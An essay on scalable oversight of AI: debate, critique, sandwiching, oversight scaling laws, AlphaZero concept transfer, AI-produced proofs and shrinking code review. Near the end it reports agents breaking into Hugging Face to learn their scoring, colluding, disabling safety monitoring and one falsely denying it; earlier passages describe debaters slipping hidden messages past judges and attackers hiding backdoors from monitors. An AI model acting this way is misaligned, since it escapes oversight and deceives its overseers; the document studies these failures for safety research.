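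In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each question it was unsure about into about nine parts, pass roughly a fifth of the parts to people, and combine all the answers. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required a web search and by 25 on questions about long texts. It fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science and didn't change on three tests of spotting deception. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions across all the subjects. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human judgement, since the model passed only 0.5% of the parts of those questions to people.

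The deception tests failed because the model split each conversation into questions about its topic. A conversation about gardening, for example, became a set of questions about gardening, none of them about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The refrigerant question could go wrong in the same way. If the agent split it into questions about cooling, cost, noise and fire, the person could answer every one correctly and still approve the plan, because nobody would think to ask whether the gas does harm elsewhere unless they already suspected it might.

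### Pointing out a flaw

In *critique*, an AI looks for flaws in the plan and tells the evaluator about them. It might report that ultraviolet light breaks up the gas high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The evaluator then has one claim to check instead of having to think of every possible harm.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier research in which critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

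Their own experiment used weaker AI models as judges. The judge saw a programming problem or visual puzzle and a stronger model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. In one condition the stronger model defended its answer alone, and in the other a critic could agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong answers.

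The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement over a single critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a critic can't help an evaluator who has no way to check its claims.

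The form of the help also affects how accurate people are. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the search results and quotations it had found. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict removed this gain, because people did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong.

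Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A combined method used the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and the majority vote of people shown the evidence elsewhere. It was 91.3% accurate over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But in a later round, when the people had become better at checking facts, the evidence no longer helped, and those who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who worked alone.

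If a critique is too hard for a person to judge, another AI can critique it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether people can judge these higher-level critiques when they can't judge the original work. For the refrigerant, a chain of critiques would help only if it ended in something the person could check, such as a measurement.

### Debate and the limited judge

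Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides who wins. In the refrigerant case, the defender of the plan argues that the gas is too stable to react with anything. The challenger replies that it is stable near the ground but that strong ultraviolet light breaks it up. The judge can settle this point without understanding the atmosphere, by looking at what happens to a sample of the gas under an ultraviolet lamp. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that the debaters do best by telling the truth.

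In theory, debate is powerful because it narrows a dispute in a similar way. Suppose the defender claims to know the result of a calculation with about a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The defender states what the calculation has produced by the halfway point. The challenger picks the half it thinks contains a mistake, and they divide that half in the same way. Because 2²⁰ is about a million, 20 rounds leave a single step, which the judge checks.

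Irving and his co-authors turned this into a result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Polynomial time is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A judge working alone within that limit can solve only the problems in the class P. With perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than P. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final step right.

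### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limited computing power. In an *obfuscated argument*, both sides may know that there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it with a reasonable amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers that goes back to Beth Barnes's work in 2020.

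Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, but the defender claims that it is prime. The defender divides the possible values of its smaller factor into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The challenger can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. But factoring such numbers is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty, so the challenger has to guess which range contains the factor. The defender then divides that range into ten smaller ones. After three rounds, the chance that the challenger has guessed correctly every time is 1 in 1,000.

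The defender can split up the claim "This plan does no harm that you would object to" in the same way. They might make a thousand separate claims, each that the gas does no harm in one particular place it could go. The challenger might have good evidence that something is wrong, such as falling measurements of ozone, without being able to say which claim is false. Obfuscation also emerged in practice, in Barnes's experiments with debate.

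*Prover-estimator debate* changes the challenger's job so that it no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how probable the various subclaims are.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine next, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it up in turn.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

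When the prover correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error, it gains points in proportion to the error's size, and the estimator loses the same number. In the example with primes, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor, which denies that the number is prime without locating the factor. The prover hasn't located it either, so it will probably choose a range with no factor, where the estimator is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so a false argument earns almost no points.

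For an honest prover to win, it must know the correct answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong has a ρ of 100.

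Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that if these conditions hold often enough and training reaches an equilibrium of the game, the prover will answer more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and a target of 95% correct answers, each condition may fail on only 1 question in 25,600. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so arguments have to be split into only a few subclaims at each level. Three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

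If a true argument is unstable, the prover loses anyway. The authors accept this because it errs on the side of safety, and because people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. But a claim that a plan does no harm anywhere is often unstable, since a single harm makes it false. Unless the prover has overlapping evidence, the person would reject good plans along with bad ones, much as if they refused everything they couldn't follow.

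### Steering a judge with true statements

Even if debate always led to the right verdict, debaters could still choose which true statements the judge hears. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe wins, but chooses evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a view about who is to blame, which was not the question being debated.

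They analyse this in a formal model where a debater reports a probability in each round and an opponent can challenge it. The debater shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden message. If Δ is small enough, the shifts have almost no effect on who wins. But over *T* rounds, the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it levels off. If the shifts are a tenth of the size, 100 times as many rounds will make up for it.

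The proposed defence lets the opponent object to a steady drift over the last *W* rounds. The smallest shift it can detect is proportional to 1/√*W*, so a window of 100 rounds can reveal shifts a tenth the size of those a single round can. The judge has more to check, and the method only guards against persistent shifts. Holland and colleagues prove that the extra information reaches the judge, but they didn't measure whether it changes anyone's mind.

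### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021 as a way to test whether AI help works for people. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the AI's help, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'. The non-experts with AI help should do better than either the non-experts or the AI alone, since otherwise people could just copy the AI.

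In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model did better than either the model alone or people without help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they would score 79% without the person catching any of the model's mistakes. That advantage would disappear once the model knew everything the person knew.

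In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, described earlier, people with help from an AI scored lower than they would have by copying its answers. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. That half scored 73% and the other half 69%, a difference too small to be sure of. Those who read the arguments did better on the questions that the AI got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis.

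### Do debates help human judges?

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 judged whether specific claims were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, which is called *consultancy*. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at 60.0%, slightly below where it had started. The comparison with consultancy favours debate because the single adviser was assigned the wrong answer about half the time, so the improvement during the debates is better evidence that debate helps.

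Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but didn't improve with a single adviser. There were only two possible answers, so judges guessing at random would score 50%. About half of the gain could therefore come from making people doubt a false belief, while the rest shows that they moved towards the truth.

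Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This would be useful for a disambiguation query, because the learner could treat a hesitant answer as "I can't tell". Groups were most accurate, at 65.3%, when they voted with each vote weighted by confidence. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

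When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer therefore can't assume that debate will help cheaper AI judges just because it helps the people they might replace.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied how manipulative arguments affect people who judge AI debates. They had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in typical debates, because the researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had already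 swayed at least one AI judge. They also told the debaters to use the tricks, so the study doesn't show whether debaters would learn to use them in training.

Judges in that study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap may reflect how hard each story was rather than speaking order, because the study used only four stories and kept the order the same in every debate about a given story.

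### New information or better reasoning?

A debate can help a judge by giving them new information or by helping them reason about what they can already see. The difference matters because people may be unable to assess a more capable AI's plan even when the AI has shown them all the relevant facts.

The early experiments mostly gave judges information they lacked. In Khan and others (2024), the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and debate improved the judge's answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage weakens when the judge can see the text. Kenton and others (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and when no text was hidden from the judge, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

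The newer studies with people don't fully separate the two. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text, but Claude knew more about supersonic aircraft than the judges did, so a debate could still teach the judges facts. Jain and colleagues included a short form of debate in their fact-checking experiment, where people could search the web. People did no better with the debate than working alone, and worse than when they saw the evidence without the arguments.

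The experiment by Elasky and colleagues shows the clearest gains in reasoning, because its judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. But those judges were AI models, and the problems had answers that a computer could check.

Debate may also be useful for training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model learns from another's judgements, and its accuracy can collapse as it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training by debate prevented this collapse. This is valuable where nobody has the right answers, because developers can't tell when the exploitation begins, so they can't stop training in time. But accuracy levelled off below what training on known answers might achieve, and nobody yet knows whether debate training also helps on questions without checkable answers.

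### As the gap in ability grows

Help that works when the AI is slightly more capable than its overseer may not work when the gap is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with language models of different abilities playing four games. In each game, an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. The researchers gave every model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating *E*_G beats an opponent with rating *E*_H with probability

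1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. But a model's rating in a game doesn't always rise with its general ability. In debate, more capable judges were better at finding the truth, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. When the task was to hide malicious behaviour in a program, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

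The researchers then calculated how well *nested* oversight would work. Here, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. If each of five steps had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. The table gives the results for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
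|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The chances fall further when the system being overseen is stronger. The exact numbers mean little outside these games, since all the players were language models and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. But the results suggest that oversight fails gradually. In that case, the limit of an evaluator's judgement depends on the kind of task and on how many errors people will accept, rather than being a fixed point like *x* = 5 in the earlier model.

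### Questions about what a person meant

The answer to "Is this plan what you meant?" depends on whether the refrigerant thins the ozone layer and on how much the person minds. Debate can establish the first but can't establish the second in the same way. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about their own preferences. It is therefore natural for the AI to provide the facts and the person to judge the plan, which fits their finding that evidence helped most without the AI's own conclusion. In Lang and Forré's theory, this kind of help corrects the person's beliefs about the plan's features without changing the weights they give those features.

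Some claims about what a person meant are also factual. A challenger might point out that the person has always avoided products that make other people ill, and the person can check this against their own memory. Debaters could test a hypothesis about the person's goals by looking for past choices that contradict it. But a debater, like the one in the bridge example, can influence the answer without saying anything false by selecting which choices to mention.

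This influence is much harder to detect when the question is about intent. Liu and colleagues could measure the effect of rhetoric because they knew who had committed the crime. If they had asked people which of two futures they preferred, a shift of 8.6 points towards the side with the better tricks would have looked like people learning something. Sandwiching has the same problem because it needs an expert to provide the right answer. The closest thing to an expert on what someone meant is that person after they have studied the plan properly, and whoever chooses the study materials could steer them too.

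Researchers could partly check for steering by giving similar groups of people different, accurate debates about the same plan. If 90% of each group rejects the plan, the help has probably brought out something they already cared about. If 70% reject it after one debate and 40% after another, the learner should treat the question as unanswered.

The person in 1930 may never have weighed a cool house against the health of strangers decades later. Even an honest debate that gave them all the facts could lead them to form a view they didn't have when they made the request. If the learner then records that view as what they originally meant, it will have learned a preference that the debate helped create.

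## Evidence from AI systems that already exceed people

Most experiments so far create a gap in ability by choosing evaluators who know less than the researchers. In chess and parts of mathematics, AI systems already outperform people, and in software they now write code faster than people can read it. None of these systems outperforms people at everything, but they offer some evidence about whether, as systems improve, people stop understanding outcomes before or after optimization becomes dangerous.

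### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess programs have outplayed the best humans since the 1990s. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached that level by playing against itself, without studying human games, and some of its moves look odd even to experts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position where a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a more exposed square, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the good square. The detour seems to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together and still have the better position, whereas White would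 be losing if the pawn hadn't moved.

To find out whether people could learn such ideas, Schut and colleagues first had to find them inside AlphaZero's network:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and some lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations with *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
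3. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually got the relevant positions wrong, could learn it from examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% of what was left because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Fewer than 20 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The researchers then tested 13 concepts on four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

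| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If studying made no difference and each change was equally likely to be up or down, a result at least this good would happen about once in 18 tries. The study had no comparison group that studied something else. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general.

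One of the failures involved the concept of giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but chose a different kind of move after studying. The 2023 version also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, perhaps because they still favored familiar strategies. An evaluator answering a disambiguation query could likewise consider the right answer and reject it.

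The study supports Vlerick's view that people with help can grasp more than they could alone. But it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers first filtered out nearly everything that another program couldn't learn from examples. They also struggled to put the remaining concepts into words. A player who has learned a concept without being able to state it can probably handle similar positions, but may not notice when the concept stops applying.

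Research on AlphaZero somewhat eases the worry about ontology mismatch, which is that an AI's concepts might not correspond to human ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues compared the activations that AlphaZero's games and human games produced in one layer of the network. The activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. This is only a rough measure of how many concepts each set of games contains, but it suggests a large overlap.

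Chess is a clear case where people can no longer follow a system's plans, yet no danger results. It is also an unusually favourable case, because the program can only move pieces and everyone agrees what checkmate is, so nobody has to ask what AlphaZero's designers meant by winning.

### Proofs that people can follow and proofs that only a computer has read

AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. People could usually check the results, but they read some of the arguments themselves and trusted a program to check others.

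The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each point in space to another point using polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. In July 2026, mathematicians using Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it isn't reversible because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

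Checking this takes a short calculation, and people posted checks on the day of the announcement. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program. Understanding why it works was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the example at first looks like a "massive miracle" because 1,299 coefficients all have to cancel.

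The day after the announcement, Tao gave a geometric explanation that starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product, which is why three points end up in the same place. One step still rested on a calculation for which Tao had no satisfying geometric reason. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen looked for a more elementary explanation and could account for which terms appear in the formulas, but not for their coefficients.

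People could also follow two later results, though an AI had done the part they had found too hard. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts had gone through the proof and understood it, and that a computer had also checked it. In December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample in a five-page paper. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed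 proof checkers.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language whose programs a computer can check. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. A person who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 60 years to read them all. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is shorter but still far too long to read. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform for that project.

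People trust these proofs because they trust Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. That trust seems reasonable, and in one respect the kernel did better than human readers. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a flaw in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification of finite simple groups depends on (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. Axiom's version proves the theorem differently.

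With a proof checker, people only have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. This is usually much easier than judging the proof, but it still matters. For example, the Jacobian conjecture applies only to number systems "of characteristic zero", such as the complex numbers. Suppose a mathematician forgot that condition when writing the formal statement. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, the formula *x* − *x*² has derivative 1 − 2*x* = 1, but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. A system asked to refute the conjecture could return this formula, and the checker would accept it. It would be useless to the mathematician, much as the microscopic smiley faces would have been useless to Hibbard. The mathematician would see the mistake immediately and correct the statement.

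Goals in the world can rarely be stated as briefly as a theorem. "A cooler house that harms nobody" would need a definition of harm that included damage to the ozone layer before anyone had thought of that risk. Debate tries to give people something similarly small to check when there is no formal statement, but its judges make mistakes that a proof checker wouldn't. Unlike a plan for the atmosphere, an incomprehensible proof is also harmless in itself, so once people know it is correct, they can accept it without worrying about side effects.

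### More code than people can read

In software, people can be overwhelmed by work they would understand if they had time to read it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to defeat human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

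Bodkin and colleagues looked at 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, which other people can review before it becomes part of the program. The researchers compared early 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They also separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter.

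| | January–March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by a person, no AI detected | 77–78% | 79% |
| Changes reviewed by a person, AI detected | None detected | 71% |
| Changes reviewed by a person, high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | 3.9–4.1 | 1.8 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | None detected | 1.4 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, high-volume accounts | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

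The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024. People still reviewed most changes from ordinary accounts, but wrote less than half as many comments per line.

These figures probably overstate how much attention has fallen. Changes have become longer, and the line counts include files that nobody would normally read, such as automatically generated ones. The monthly figures imply that reviewers wrote about 1.45 comments per reviewed change from ordinary accounts in early 2024 and 1.14 in spring 2026, a fall of about a fifth. The review rate for the high-volume accounts was also higher in the repositories that were active throughout, at 44% in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues define those accounts by volume alone, so some of them may not use AI. When they weighted repositories by number of contributors, the difference in review rates between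 changes with and without detected AI disappeared.

Other limits could push the figures either way. The detection methods miss a lot of AI use, so many changes in the "no AI detected" rows probably involved AI. Comments are a rough sign of understanding, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say. The study also covers only public projects, while the code that matters most for advanced AI is private. The study is good evidence that human commentary hasn't kept up with the code, but it doesn't show that more mistakes are getting through.

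*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026), a paper that promotes its author's own tool, gives a simple model of how undetected mistakes could grow faster than output. It assumes that 5% of changes contain a mistake, and that reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the mistakes in them. If programmers submit 100 changes a week, one mistake gets through. If agents submit 400, there are 20 mistakes, the reviewers see five of them and catch four, and 16 get through. Output has risen fourfold and undetected mistakes sixteenfold, although the changes are no harder to understand.

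Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same problem across the economy. In their theory, computing power keeps reducing the cost of getting work done, while the cost of checking it falls much less because checking takes human time. Companies then have a reason to use work that nobody has checked. The supply of capable checkers may also shrink, because people become experts by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin that gives this concern some support. Programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well afterwards.

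Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to slow this down. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it for up to about ninety minutes, without letting them use AI to answer. If they can't explain how it works, nobody may release anything that depends on it until they can. Auditors can check a random sample instead of every piece of work. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

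One of their invented examples shows how an auditor might find such a gap. A team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically passes on the model with the best score. The team explains the design well, but when the auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, the team leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. In fact the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody had asked about this before, though everyone in the room can understand it once they look.

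No company has yet tried the audits, so nobody knows how many teams would fail. The audits also don't require the people responsible to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. With the models, the problem is already how hard the work is to understand, as well as how much of it there is.

The number of changes an agent makes is less of a problem when it asks people what they meant than when they review its code, because the agent can pick out the few cases where its hypotheses about their goal conflict. An agent that makes 400 changes might need to ask about only three. But this depends on the agent noticing the ambiguity and stopping to ask.

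### Harms that people understood afterwards

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without stopping to ask whether OpenAI meant them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another when they should have been working separately, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test calculated their scores.

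"Do the task well" and "get a high score" are two hypotheses about the goal that favor the same actions in most training, because a good score usually means good work. They differ on whether to attack another company to learn about the scoring. If an agent had asked whether OpenAI wanted that, anyone there could have said no without knowing how the attack would work. In the numerical model, this is like the plan at *x* = 4, which people can still judge.

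OpenAI disclosed more cases in the autumn and had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A few days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

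In the monitoring cases, the agents failed to ask whether they could interfere with monitoring while finishing a job, which their instructions didn't specify. A KWIK learner whose hypotheses disagreed about this would have output ⊥, and a person could easily have answered. These agents instead acted on the more permissive reading. Better explanations and better-informed evaluators would not have helped, because nobody consulted an evaluator.

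It is less clear why the agents didn't ask. They may not have noticed any ambiguity, or their training may have rewarded them for finishing without interruptions. They may also have predicted what people would say and carried on anyway, which would be a problem of motivation that no method of asking questions can solve. That explanation best fits the false denial, but one case is not enough to settle the question.

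An easy answer might not have fixed the problem either. With current models, nobody can be sure that telling the agents "no" would weaken their goal of getting a high score by any means. They might just look for the scoring rules elsewhere.

These incidents were also much smaller than the disasters in the theoretical argument. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website for Medicare data. Australia's prime minister called the breach completely unacceptable but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). So the incidents show that agents can start to do harm while people still understand what the agents are doing, but not that people would still understand the options of an agent capable of a catastrophe.

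### Which threshold came first

Of the three possible orders, the incidents fit the one where AI systems become dangerous before their output becomes too hard for people to understand. Chess and the formal proof of the classification fit the opposite order, since people can't follow everything these systems produce but haven't been harmed by it.

The difference seems to lie in what each system can affect. Search reach covers both finding unfamiliar options and carrying them out, and a system may be much better at one than the other. AlphaZero finds moves that surprise world champions but can carry them out only on a chessboard. OpenAI's agents pursued fairly ordinary aims, such as finding out how a test is marked, but they had access to real computer systems. An agent may therefore become dangerous when somebody connects it to something important, even if it has become no better at finding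 unfamiliar plans.

If this order is typical, people still have time to correct agents' goals by studying cases they understand, and getting agents to ask is currently more urgent than making hard questions answerable.

But the order may be partly an illusion. People report the incidents they notice, and they are more likely to notice harm they understand. The record would contain only incidents people understand if there were no others, but also if nobody could detect the others.

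How much we can infer from the record depends on how often people would notice an incident they didn't understand. Suppose they notice half of the comprehensible incidents, so that 19 reports imply about 38 incidents, and suppose there have also been 38 incomprehensible ones. If people notice 1% of the incomprehensible incidents, there is a 68% chance that they have noticed none, so we can infer very little from the lack of reports. If they notice 10%, that chance is only about 2%, so the lack of reports is good evidence that there have been far fewer than 38.

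The higher figure is more plausible when people can't understand a plan but can easily see its result. A chess player who can't follow AlphaZero's strategy still knows that they have lost. If an agent emptied a bank account by a method that nobody could work out, the bank would still know the money was missing. Among OpenAI's disclosures, the monitoring incidents come closest to this, because people could see what the agents had done but couldn't fully explain why. The lower figure is more plausible when the result itself is hard to see, as with a gradual change in what people believe or a gas that slowly damages the ozone layer.

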